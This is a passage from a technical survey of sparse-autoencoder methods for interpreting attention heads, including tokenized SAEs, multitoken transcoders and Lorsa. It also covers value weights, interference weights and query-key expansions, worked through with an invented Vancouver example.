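The paper's input dictionary comes from the SAEs that Joseph Bloom released for GPT-2 small's residual stream. Each layer has its own dictionary, so anyone using these SAEs needs the one for the hidden state that enters the chosen attention layer.

Kissane and colleagues' whole-layer SAEs have 24,576 features in most layers and 49,152 in layers 5 and 7. Twelve single-head dictionaries of 2,048 features also total 24,576, so both methods give most layers the same number of output features. They also train on OpenWebText, with a learning rate of about 0.001. After each reset of dead features, they cut the learning rate to a tenth and raise it again over 1,000 steps. Each GPT-2 SAE took one night to train on a single A100 GPU.

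Friedman and colleagues say they follow Kissane and colleagues in using 64-token sequences, but the earlier paper's appendix gives 128. The length matters because attention spreads over more tokens in a longer text, so an SAE trained only on short sequences may reconstruct a head's output less well on longer ones.

Kissane and colleagues report three measures for each SAE. The number of active features is the average per token. The share of features judged interpretable comes from a sample of 30 per layer. The loss recovered compares the model's prediction loss in three conditions: with the original attention output ($L$), with the SAE's reconstruction in its place ($L_{\text{SAE}}$), and with zeros in its place ($L_0$):

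$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}$$

| Model and layer | Active features | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| GPT-2 small, 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| GPT-2 small, 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 small, 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 small, 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
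| GPT-2 small, 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 small, 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 small, 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| GPT-2 small, 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
| GPT-2 small, 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| GPT-2 small, 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| GPT-2 small, 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

The intervals for layers 0 and 8 do not overlap, so the drop between them is probably real, but most differences between neighbouring layers could be due to chance. Two of the paper's authors made the judgments together. They used a fairly strict standard, looking for a clear pattern in all 20 of a feature's strongest examples and in a sample of weaker ones, but they excluded dead features. In layer 8, about four in ten sampled features had no clear meaning. A weighted sum can correctly explain the activation of such a feature even though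 nobody can say what the feature represents.

The loss recovered can mislead because it depends on how much the zeros raise the loss. Suppose the normal loss is 3.30. If zeros raise it to 3.50 and the SAE raises it to 3.34, the SAE recovers 80%. In another layer, zeros might raise the loss to 8.30 and the SAE to 3.35. That SAE recovers 99%, even though it raises the loss by 0.05 rather than 0.04. Kissane and colleagues recommend recording the raw losses as well.

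### Choosing a sparsity rule

Both recipes use a ReLU and the usual L1 penalty on the activations. Because the penalty grows with activation size, training makes activations smaller than accurate reconstruction requires, a known side effect called shrinkage. In a weighted sum, shrinkage on the input side makes the feature terms too small and moves the difference into the error.

Three newer kinds of SAE control sparsity without the L1 penalty. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and leaves values above the threshold unchanged.

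The activation rule matters most for the output dictionary. An output feature's pre-activation splits into contributions in the same way under every rule, but the cut-off differs. With ReLU, the feature is active if the sum is above zero, and with JumpReLU, if it is above the feature's threshold. With TopK, the sum must also be among the k largest for that token. A pre-activation of 0.8 may be enough on one token and too little on another, so the feature's sum alone doesn't determine whether it is active. ReLU or JumpReLU is therefore more convenient for the output dictionary. TopK doesn't cause this problem for the input dictionary, because the sum uses the input activations as given.

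BatchTopK usually switches to a fixed threshold after training, which restores a simple cut-off but can change how many features are active. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a BatchTopK MLP transcoder with a budget of 360 active features per token had only 289 active when in use. It roughly matched TopK with a separate limit for each layer on one measure of how much of the model's computation passed through features, and came last of four designs on another. It is worth counting active features on real text rather than relying on the training setting.

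Matryoshka SAEs change the structure of the dictionary and can be combined with any of these rules. During training, the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the hidden state alone, then a larger part that contains the first must do the same, and so on. This encourages broad features early in the dictionary and specific ones later. It aims to prevent gaps in the broad features, which can occur in an ordinary SAE. For example, a "city" feature may respond to other cities but stay inactive on "Vancouver" because a "Vancouver" feature activates instead. The weighted sum for "Vancouver" would then have no city term, even though the head may treat all cities alike.

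Friedman and colleagues suggest trying other kinds of SAE in future work, but they think it would be more promising to train the input and output dictionaries together and reward pairs that give short rules.

### Residual-stream features or embedding features

The input dictionary usually describes the residual stream, but one could also train an SAE on the embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. One could then list every token that activates a feature without searching through texts. Rare words would also count as much as common ones during training, whereas the training data for an SAE trained on text contains "the" far more often than "Vancouver".

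There are two drawbacks. GPT-2's embedding matrix has only about 50,000 rows, so a dictionary with 24,576 features would have about one feature for every two tokens and could easily memorise words instead of finding what they share. Beyond the first layer, most of what the attention and MLP layers have added to the hidden state would end up in the error.

Friedman and colleagues get much of the benefit in the first layer by translating ordinary residual-stream features into words. An embedding SAE therefore seems most useful for models where even the first-layer features are hard to label.

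### Tokenized SAEs

Many residual-stream features mostly represent single words, which Dooms and Wilhelm attribute to the training data. In OpenWebText, many short word sequences are over a million times more common than an arbitrary sequence of the same length. An SAE can greatly reduce its average error by using features to represent the common ones. Consistent with this, the public GPT-2 SAEs reconstruct common tokens more accurately than rare ones, and with fewer active features. Dooms and Wilhelm judged more than half of the first 21 features in the layer-8 dictionary to be uninteresting, including features for "in", "told" and "With". Friedman and colleagues take their input features from the same family of SAEs.

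Their solution, the tokenized SAE, adds the lookup table mentioned earlier. If $\ell(w)$ is the stored vector for token $w$, the expansion of a hidden state becomes

$$x_i = b + \ell(w_i) + \sum_j f_j(x_i)\, d_j + \varepsilon(x_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the token at position $i$. The encoder does not use the table, so it computes the activations as before. Dooms and Wilhelm initialize each stored vector to half the hidden state that the model computes for the token without context. Each vector changes only when its token appears, so they give the table a learning rate of 0.01, up to 100 times the rate for the rest of the SAE. The table adds 3–5% to the training time and roughly doubles the memory for common SAE sizes.

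In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs reconstructed hidden states as well as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Across the GPT-2 layers tested, the tokenized SAEs reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality 6 to 10 times faster. In three layers of Pythia-1.4B, a larger model, replacing the hidden state with an ordinary TopK reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 7.6%, 8.1% and 15.5%, compared with 4.5%, 5.5% and 12.1% for the tokenized version. Dooms and Wilhelm call the Pythia SAEs undertrained because they used only 70 million training tokens.

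There is less evidence that the features are better. Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features from each of five SAEs without knowing which SAE they came from, using a scale from 1 for single words to 5 for deep meaning. The token table raised the average from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for ordinary L1 SAEs. But the public SAE, which has no table, scored 2.5, so the gain over a good existing dictionary may be modest.

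Putting the new reconstruction into the weighted sum, with LayerNorm left out, gives

$$h_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \Big[\, \ell(w_i) \cdot W_V^\top u + \sum_j f_j(x_i)\, v_j \Big] + \text{bias} + \text{error}$$

The first term in the brackets, the word's term, contains an attention weight and a number that a researcher can look up in advance for any token, but no activation.

A drawback of tokenized SAEs is that the word's term combines everything "Vancouver" means regardless of context, so being a city and being in Canada no longer have separate terms. Training a second SAE on the stored vectors could separate them again, and this second SAE would be close to an SAE on embeddings. A tokenized SAE alone works well for testing whether a head uses the word or its context, but poorly for finding which property of the word the head uses.

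### Multitoken transcoders

In all these setups, the input and output dictionaries come from separate training runs, and neither takes account of how attention moves information. A multitoken transcoder learns both sides together. It takes in the hidden states of the whole text and predicts the attention layer's output at every position. Jermyn and colleagues build it from three parts:

1. An encoder, like that of an SAE, computes the activation $g_j(x_i)$ of each feature on each source token.
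2. A head loading vector gives each feature one number per head, $\lambda_j^h$. These numbers combine the original heads' attention weights into a pattern for that feature, $A^j_{t,i} = \sum_h \lambda_j^h\, a^h_{t,i}$, which moves the activation to the destination.
3. A decoder vector $d_j$ writes the result there. The predicted output is $\sum_j d_j \sum_{i \le t} A^j_{t,i}\, g_j(x_i)$, plus a bias.

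The same feature thus has an activation at the source and another at the destination, and the dictionary includes the link between them. A feature can draw on several heads, which addresses attention superposition. The loadings can also be negative. Jermyn and colleagues often found features that give the current token a positive weight and the previous token a negative one, though they were unsure what these features do.

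Researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising inputs, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features mainly used heads already known to perform induction.

To test whether learning both sides together helps, Anthropic trained an ordinary SAE and a separate decoder that moved each SAE feature through one head. This combination did slightly better than a transcoder with the same one-head limit when very few features were active. Otherwise it did about as well or considerably worse, and its features were much harder to interpret. In a less formal comparison, the transcoder had only a small advantage over ordinary SAE features that were each moved through their most relevant head. These results give some support to joint training, but they come from a single model and Anthropic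 presents them as preliminary.

Using a multitoken transcoder also changes the weighted sum. Each feature's value at the destination is a sum over source tokens, with only one term per token. The encoder's pre-activation at each source token is a sum of terms from residual-stream features, but a ReLU sets negative totals to zero before attention adds the tokens together. Each token's term therefore can't be split exactly among the residual-stream features that produced it.

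Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer multitoken transcoders to SAEs on attention outputs because a researcher can see each feature at both the source and the destination. SAEs are easier to train because they need only one position at a time instead of whole texts. Neither method explains why the original heads attend where they do.

### Low-rank sparse attention

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns attention patterns of its own. It is the method He and colleagues used in the imitation experiment described above. They replace an attention layer with thousands of small heads and train these to predict the layer's output from its input. Each Lorsa head reads one direction of the hidden state, $w^h$, and writes one direction, $o^h$. Leaving out biases, its activation at the destination and the layer's predicted output are

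$$z^h_t = \sum_{i \le t} a^h_{t,i}\; w^h \cdot x_i, \qquad \hat y_t = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z^h_t\, o^h$$

The attention weights $a^h_{t,i}$ here belong to the Lorsa head, and only the $K$ heads with the largest activations contribute on each token.

Lorsa fits the weighted sum well because no ReLU comes between the hidden state and the attention average. Expanding $x_i$ with an input SAE gives terms of the familiar form, $a^h_{t,i}\, f_j(x_i)\, (d_j \cdot w^h)$, where $d_j \cdot w^h$ is the value weight. Each Lorsa head acts as an output feature with its own attention pattern. The expansion still needs an input dictionary. He and colleagues trained SAEs on Lorsa's inputs and outputs to help interpret the heads.

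| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate query-key circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 256 | 1,024 |

He and colleagues drew the training data for each model from 800 million tokens. A Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the layer it imitates, even though groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share their query and key matrices. Giving every head its own full-size matrices would make the layer far larger, and shrinking the matrices below their original size made the imitation much worse. Because they share these matrices, the heads in a group attend to the same tokens and differ only in what they read and write.

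Some Lorsa heads are very specific. When Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62=", three of them carry information about the first number to the last position. The first responds to numbers from 27 to 43, the second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that activates all three. In Pythia-160M, a Lorsa induction head for the word "you" draws almost equally on two of the model's original heads, so a single-head SAE would have captured only about half of it.

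He and colleagues also used GPT-4o to test whether short descriptions could predict the behaviour of Lorsa heads and SAE features in Pythia-160M. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, and the other 15 showed no clear difference. Lorsa is therefore about as interpretable as an SAE of the same size, and its main advantage is that it represents attention explicitly.

Lorsa has considerable weaknesses. Most of its heads never become active, a problem that He and colleagues also had with attention SAEs. In one test, it left around 11% of the variation in the attention output unexplained. And because Lorsa learns its own attention weights, a sum built from it describes Lorsa's computation, which may attend to different tokens than the original model does. Jermyn and colleagues tried a similar replacement layer and found some heads they could interpret, but they set the approach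 aside after failing to resolve training difficulties.

According to the *Qwen3-1.7B* page on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released Lorsa dictionaries for that model in April 2026. Each layer's dictionary has about 16,000 heads, with 64 active at a time. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how the team combines these dictionaries with MLP transcoders, so that sparse components replace both the attention and MLP layers. For each Lorsa head in a prompt, the site also lists the query and key features that contributed most to that head's attention.

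## How weights relate to activation strengths

Each term in the weighted sum is the product of an attention weight, an input activation and a value weight. Only the value weight stays the same for every text. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) make a similar split for transcoders. One feature's effect on a later feature at the same token is an activation times the dot product of a decoder vector and an encoder vector. They call the activation input-dependent and the dot product input-invariant.

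Because value weights require no text, it is tempting to read a head's behaviour straight from them. But a value weight only describes what a feature could do. How much the feature does on a given text depends on several other quantities, shown here for the city feature in the invented Vancouver example:

| Quantity | Value | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Value weight | 0.30 | the trained model and dictionaries |
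| Input activation | 4.0 | the source token and the text before it |
| Contribution | 0.72 | the weight, the input activation and the head's attention |
| Output activation | 0.835 | all contributions, the bias, the error and the cut-off |

Calling the city feature "strong" could mean that it has a large weight, that it is very active on this token, or that it contributes a lot to this sum.

### Rescaling a feature

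The size of a value weight is partly a matter of units. Suppose we double the city feature's decoder vector and halve its encoder vector and constant. Its activation on "Vancouver" falls from 4.0 to 2.0 and its value weight rises from 0.30 to 0.60, but its contribution is still 0.6 × 2.0 × 0.60 = 0.72. In general, for any positive number $k$,

$$d_j \to k\, d_j, \qquad f_j \to f_j / k, \qquad v_j \to k\, v_j$$

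leaves both the contribution and the SAE's reconstruction unchanged.

Rescaling can also change the order of the weights. The Canada feature has a value weight of 0.25, and the city feature has 0.30. If we doubled only the Canada feature's decoder vector, its weight would rise to 0.50 and rank first, although the model and the contributions would be the same. Value weights are therefore comparable only under a stated norm, usually decoder vectors of length 1. Alternatively, we can multiply each weight by the feature's typical activation when active, since rescaling does not affect this product. If typical activations are 4.0 for the city feature and 2.0 for the Canada feature, the products are 1.2 and 0.5. This method requires running the model on text to measure typical activations.

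An output feature's scale can still vary when the lengths of the input features' decoder vectors are fixed. If we multiplied an output feature's encoder vector and constant by ten, and divided its decoder vector by ten, all its value weights would be ten times larger. In Friedman and colleagues' examples, "If" has a value weight of 0.139 for the "then" feature, and "vehicle" has a value weight of 0.145 for the feature about cars. We can safely compare the weights of "vehicle" and "truck" for the same output feature, but comparing "vehicle" with "If" means little unless their output features are on the same scale.

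The SAE's activation rule determines how freely one can rescale a feature. With ReLU, rescaling changes nothing else. With JumpReLU, the threshold must be scaled by the same factor as the activation. With TopK, rescaling one feature can change which features are active, because the rule compares activations across features. Halving the city feature's activation could drop it out of the top $k$, making its contribution zero.

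### From the sum to the activation

The contributions, bias and error in the Vancouver example add up to a pre-activation of 0.835. What happens next depends on the output dictionary's cut-off:

| Rule | Output activation |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.835 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.6 | 0.835 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.0 | 0 |
| TopK with $k = 2$, when two other features have 1.4 and 0.9 | 0 |

The cut-off also affects how much the activation changes when a contribution is removed. Suppose we remove the Canada feature, which contributes 0.30, and keep the attention weights fixed. The pre-activation falls from 0.835 to 0.535. Under ReLU, the activation also falls by 0.30. Under JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.6, the output feature switches off, so the activation falls by 0.835. With a threshold of 1.0, the output feature was already off, so removing the Canada feature doesn't change the activation. A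 contribution is a share of the pre-activation, and it equals the effect on the activation only if the output feature is active both before and after the change.

A feature can receive large contributions and still be off. If the bias in the example were −1.5 instead of −0.2, the same contributions would give a pre-activation of −0.465, and all these rules would normally give zero. Large negative contributions can also keep a feature off. An analysis that starts from active output features misses these cases, so it can easily give the impression that "Vancouver" always activates the "English" feature. Checking some texts where the supposed cause is present but the output feature is off would help correct this impression.

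### When a large weight does not matter

Averaged over many destination tokens, the contribution of input feature $j$ is

$$v_j \times \mathrm{average}\Big(\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, f_j(x_i)\Big)$$

The second factor measures how much the head uses the feature, and it can be close to zero even when the feature's value weight is large. The feature may be very rare, or it may be common but active only on tokens that receive little attention from the head. For example, a comma feature with a weight of 0.50 and an activation of 4.0 contributes only 0.002 if commas receive an attention weight of 0.001.

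The input feature may also never appear together with the output feature. For example, a feature for French recipes could have a large positive weight for the "English" feature, while other features in recipes always make strong negative contributions. The recipe feature would then add to many pre-activations without ever helping to activate the "English" feature.

Researchers can check for this by averaging contributions over a dataset. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a measure of this kind from Ameisen and colleagues, called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). In simplified form, a target-weighted average is

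$$\frac{\mathrm{average}(z_t\, C_t)}{\mathrm{average}(z_t)}$$

where $z_t$ is the output activation at token $t$ and $C_t$ is the input feature's contribution there. Tokens where the output feature is off count for nothing, and tokens where it is very active count most. If the output feature is active on two tokens, with activations of 0.8 and 0.2, and the input feature contributes 0.7 and 0.1, the average is 0.58. The recipe feature would get zero.

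According to Golimblevskaia and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues found that these averages often differ substantially from the raw weights. The averages also depend on the dataset. For example, a link between two medical features may look unused in sports articles but matter a lot in case reports. Raw weights don't depend on the dataset, but they include all the links the model never uses.

### Interference weights

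Many of the unused links are probably by-products of superposition. Features that overlap have a nonzero dot product even if a link between them serves no function in the model. Researchers call the resulting weights interference weights.

Attention heads are especially crowded because each head in GPT-2 small reduces the hidden state to 64 dimensions, which 24,576 input features have to share. Random directions give a rough estimate of the overlap. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.036 for the 768-dimensional residual stream and 0.125 for a 64-dimensional head. If we compared one random output direction with 24,576 random input directions in a head, the largest cosine similarity would be close to 0.5. Real features are not random, but this suggests that some fairly large value weights could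 arise by chance.

The model can tolerate interference because few features are active at once. Suppose interference gives each input feature a random weight of about 0.01, each active feature has an activation of 3, and the head attends fully to one token. With 60 active features, the random terms partly cancel and typically come to about 0.01 × 3 × √60 = 0.23. A feature with a real weight of 0.14, about the same as "If" and "vehicle" in Friedman and colleagues' examples, contributes 0.42. A constant of −0.25 in the output feature's encoder would usually suppress the noise but not the real contribution. If all 24,576 features were active, the random terms would come to about 4.7, far more than the real contribution.

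Training also does little to remove an interference weight between features that never occur together, because the weight never affects a prediction. So we should expect some of the largest interference weights to be between features from unrelated kinds of text.

On any given text, interference terms contribute to the pre-activation just as the other terms do, so dropping them would make the total wrong. They mislead when someone reads the table of value weights as a description of what the head is for.

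Golimblevskaia and colleagues try to filter out interference by assuming that a weight is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others. For links between features, they keep weights at least three standard deviations above the mean. This removes most of the noise, but if 24,576 interference weights followed a normal distribution, about 33 would still pass by chance. A threshold of four standard deviations would let through fewer than one on average but would discard more real links.

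### Encoder, decoder or gradient

So far, we have defined the value weight using the output feature's encoder vector. Kamath and colleagues use its decoder vector instead, and other researchers use gradients. These choices can give quite different weights for the same pair of features.

In an invented example where vectors have only two numbers, the "English" output feature has the decoder vector (1, 0) and a "French" output feature has (0.6, 0.8). These vectors overlap, so if the encoder also used (1, 0) for "English", it would detect some English whenever French was present. The SAE can avoid this by giving "English" the encoder vector (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with the English direction and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the French one.

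Suppose an input feature makes the head write one unit in the French direction. Its weight for "English" is 0 if we use the encoder vector and 0.6 if we use the decoder vector, even though the two vectors are fairly well aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Liu and Deng report high alignment between the two vectors in the SAEs for Gemma 2, but similar vectors can still give quite different weights, as here.

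The encoder vector is the right choice for explaining why an output feature is active. The decoder vector is more useful for determining what the head passes on, because a later layer that reads along (1, 0) would receive 0.6 units from the French direction whether or not the "English" feature was active.

A gradient measures how much a small change in the input feature would change the output feature. With attention and normalisation frozen, the gradient for the city feature in the Vancouver example is the attention weight times the encoder-based weight, 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18.

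An ordinary gradient also includes the effect of changes in attention. Suppose each unit of the city feature raises the attention score of "Vancouver" by 0.5. A small increase in the feature would then shift some attention to "Vancouver" from the start marker and "speaks", which would raise the gradient from 0.18 to about 0.39. The higher value better estimates the effect of a small change. But multiplying it by the feature's activation of 4.0 to get a contribution gives 1.56, almost twice the whole pre-activation. Ordinary gradients therefore do not split the pre-activation into parts.

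The gradient of the output feature's activation after a ReLU is zero whenever the feature is off, so it can't be used to find what almost activated the feature. The gradient of the pre-activation avoids this problem.

### What weights predict on their own

Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested how far weights can go with a method called WeightLens, which describes transcoder features by the words that activate them. It works through the model layer by layer:

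1. It takes the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token embedding and keeps the outliers as candidate words. The threshold is 4 standard deviations for GPT-2 and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
2. It finds features in earlier layers with unusually large weights for the feature, and adds the words that describe them to the candidates.
3. It runs the model on the candidates and keeps only the words that activate the feature.

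The last step also assumes that if the weights strongly link a word to a feature, and the link reflects what the feature does, then the word should activate the feature in any context or none. If the word does not activate the feature, WeightLens gives the feature no description. The method needs no dataset, as Golimblevskaia and colleagues say, but it does run the model and use activations to check the explanations it derives from the weights.

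At least one word passed this check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share drops in the middle layers. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was the hardest to interpret from weights. Most of the features active there respond to very specific contexts, even though only about six are active per token, which would normally be a good sign. Some later layers are easier to interpret. In layer 21, many features link a word to its usual continuation, as in "apologize for".

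The researchers then had a language model score the descriptions of about 250 features per layer. WeightLens descriptions did as well as or better than descriptions based on strongly activating texts at helping a language model write new texts that activate the feature, and at identifying texts that activate it more than random ones do. They did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature is active only on texts that match the description. This suggests that a validated word is often only part of what a feature responds to. The 58.8% for GPT-2 is therefore the share of features that weights explain at least partly, and the share they explain fully is presumably lower.

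Features without a validated word also tended to have poor descriptions from the activation-based methods. Some features are hard to describe by any of these methods, so missing information in the weights doesn't explain all the failures.

Liu and Deng identified the output tokens each feature directly promotes by multiplying its decoder vector by the matrix that turns hidden states into next-token scores. A feature passed their test if its top tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to more than half in the last.

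These averages depend heavily on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each of the three at the median of a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. When they moved the cut-offs from the 25th percentile to the 75th, the share for Gemma-2-9B fell from 50.5% to 10.0%. The estimate that about a quarter of features predict output tokens is therefore largely a result of their choice of cut-offs. The way the share changes with depth is much more stable, and its rank correlation with the original pattern stayed above 0.95 across all the cut-offs they tried.

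They also asked a language model whether each feature's top tokens had one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed well with the test, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the sample left out features that passed only one or two of the three criteria, on which agreement would probably be lower.

The best evidence that these weights matter comes from removing features. On texts where a feature was most active, Liu and Deng set it to zero and measured how much the score changed for the token it was supposed to promote. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a comparable feature that had failed the test changed the score by about 0.1 or less. So the weights correctly predicted which tokens would be affected. But the experiment used each feature's strongest examples, so the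 effect may be much smaller at ordinary activations.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues study links between MLP features, and Liu and Deng study links to output tokens, so neither study directly tests value weights for attention heads. Value weights are harder to use alone because even a perfect table of them leaves out where the head attends.

### How far the token determines the activation

Weights are more informative when an input feature's activation depends mostly on the current word. If the city feature always activates at about 4 on "Vancouver", a researcher can multiply 4 by the value weight and then needs only the attention weight to predict the contribution. If its activation ranges from 0 to 8 depending on the context, the researcher also needs to know the activation in that context.

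Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, measured how much a few tokens contribute to the total activation of features that seemed to represent reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning texts and ordinary web text. They then calculated how much of each feature's total activation over all tokens came from its 30 most strongly activating tokens. These 30 tokens contributed more than half of the total for 30% of the selected features in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on a set of mathematics problems, the lowest result, and for 78% in layer 27 of the same model on general questions, the highest.

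The selection may have favoured features for words such as "let" and "so" that are common in written reasoning, so these figures do not describe SAE features in general. The measure can also overstate how much features depend on words. A rare feature that activates on only 25 different tokens in the sample would score 100% even if context determined every activation. A different version of the paper gives 51% to 83% for the same models, layers and datasets, so the result seems sensitive to details of the setup.

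The researchers also tested more directly whether features depend on words, by inserting each feature's top tokens into ordinary texts of up to 64 tokens. In the simplest version, they inserted three tokens. They counted a feature as at least weakly token-driven if its average activation rose by 0.2 standard deviations or more and the change was statistically significant. In Llama-3.1-8B, 83% of the selected features met this standard for the mathematics dataset and 67% for general questions. In Gemma-2-9B, 46% and 43% did. Words alone can thus raise the activation of many features that look abstract, though the share depends on the model.

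Labeling an input feature "planning" may make its contribution to the weighted sum sound like evidence of a complex process, when the feature mainly detects "Let's". The sum is calculated the same way whatever the label, so it cannot reveal this kind of mistake. Ma and colleagues used another language model to search for counterexamples to features that had passed the insertion test. For every feature they examined, the model found texts without reasoning that activated the feature and texts with reasoning that did not.

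### Whether strength has a graded meaning

A feature with an activation of 4 is not necessarily "twice as present" as one with an activation of 2. Kissane and colleagues examined an induction feature for "board", which is active when an earlier sequence in the text suggests that "board" comes next. They found that the feature was specific to this situation except at its weakest activations, so a weak activation is less reliable evidence of it.

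Interference may cause some weak activations. With a ReLU, the feature is active whenever its pre-activation is above zero, so a few small random terms can be enough to activate it. A JumpReLU threshold would remove many of these cases. Other weak activations may be partial matches, such as a sequence that resembles the earlier one without repeating it exactly. The sum can help distinguish the two, because a partial match should have one or two sizeable contributions from relevant tokens, while interference should have many small contributions from unrelated ones.

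The activation strength can change even when the meaning stays the same. Suppose a longer version of the Vancouver text contains more tokens that attract attention, and the attention weight on "Vancouver" falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If the extra tokens contribute nothing, the pre-activation of the "English" feature drops from 0.835 to 0.31. "Vancouver" still indicates Canada as strongly as before, so it would be a mistake to read the drop as lower confidence that the person speaks English.

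A feature can also activate at the same strength for different reasons. Golimblevskaia and colleagues grouped the texts that activate a feature according to which earlier features and attention heads contributed most. In layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B, they found an average of 4.5 groups per feature, compared with 1.05 in the first layer. A single list of the most important inputs for a feature with several groups would mix several patterns and could omit the less common ones.

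Golimblevskaia and colleagues sample examples from the full range of a feature's activation strengths. They sort the activations into 20 bins by strength and draw 100 examples, chosen so that rare, strong activations appear alongside common, weak ones. They consider this a more faithful picture of what the feature does than the strongest examples alone. Their scores don't clearly confirm this, because the best descriptions came from a version that used only the strongest examples. But that version also drew on about 100 times as much text (2.3 billion tokens instead of 24 million), so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the sampling and how much from the larger dataset.

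## Explaining the attention weights in terms of features

The sums so far take the attention weights as given. In the invented Vancouver example, the head gives "Vancouver" an attention weight of 0.6, which scales everything "Vancouver" contributes, but the sums don't explain why the weight is 0.6 rather than 0.1. A head computes its attention weights from hidden states, so features can help explain them too. We can split the attention score (the number before the softmax) exactly, but this only partly explains the attention weight.

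### Expanding the attention score

If we combine the query and key matrices into $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, the score for a destination token at position $t$ and a source token at position $i$ is

$$s_{t,i} = (W_Q x_t) \cdot (W_K x_i) = x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_i$$

Models usually divide this by the square root of the head's width, which is 8 in GPT-2 small, but we can include that factor in $W_{QK}$.

Both hidden states are sums of a bias, features and an error. Substituting both sums and multiplying out gives

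$$s_{t,i} = \underbrace{\sum_j \sum_k f_j(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, q_{jk}}_{\text{feature pairs}} + \underbrace{\sum_k f_k(x_i)\, b^\top W_{QK} d_k + \hat x_t^\top W_{QK}\, b}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon(x_t)^\top W_{QK}\, x_i + \hat x_t^\top W_{QK}\, \varepsilon(x_i)}_{\text{error}}$$

$$q_{jk} = d_j^\top W_{QK}\, d_k$$

Here $\hat x_t$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x_t$. A feature on the destination token is a query feature, and a feature on the source token is a key feature. The query-key weight $q_{jk}$ is how much a query feature and a key feature together raise the score when both have an activation of 1. Kamath and colleagues call this expansion QK attribution, and Friedman and colleagues use the same idea in GPT-2 small.

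In the Vancouver example, the score of "Vancouver" might split like this:

| On "speaks" | On "Vancouver" | Calculation | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| verb, 3.0 | city, 4.0 | 3.0 × 4.0 × 0.15 | 1.80 |
| SAE bias | city, 4.0 | 4.0 × 0.05 | 0.20 |
| verb, 3.0 | Canada, 2.0 | 3.0 × 2.0 × (−0.02) | −0.12 |
| error terms | | | −0.09 |

The total is 1.79. If the start marker scores 1.10 and "speaks" scores 0, the softmax gives the earlier weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The Canada feature slightly lowers the score, even though it raises the "English" feature once the head attends to "Vancouver". This is possible because a feature's query-key and value weights are separate numbers and can have opposite signs.

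The second row describes a standing tendency to attend to cities, whatever the destination token is. Terms with the SAE's bias on the key side work differently. They are the same for every source token, so they cancel in the softmax and we can ignore them. (With layer normalisation they cancel only approximately.)

Expanding the attention score into pairs of features produces many more terms than the value sum. If each token has 60 active features, a pair of tokens has 3,600 feature pairs. For one GPT-2 small head, a full table of query-key weights using the 24,576-feature dictionary has about 604 million entries, compared with about 50 million value weights. Reconstruction error also affects both the query and the key, so if the features captured 90% of what the head reads from each token, feature pairs would account for only about 81% of the score.

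### Normalisation and rotary position encoding

Layer normalisation changes the query-key expansion much as it changes the value sum. We fold the gains into the query and key matrices and divide each activation by its token's scale, so a feature pair contributes

$$\frac{f_j(x_t)}{\sigma_t}\, \frac{f_k(x_i)}{\sigma_i}\, \tilde q_{jk}$$

The destination's scale $\sigma_t$ affects all source tokens equally, but the source's scale $\sigma_i$ differs between them, so leaving out $\sigma_i$ can change which token appears to score highest. Any bias in the normalisation layer becomes part of the bias terms.

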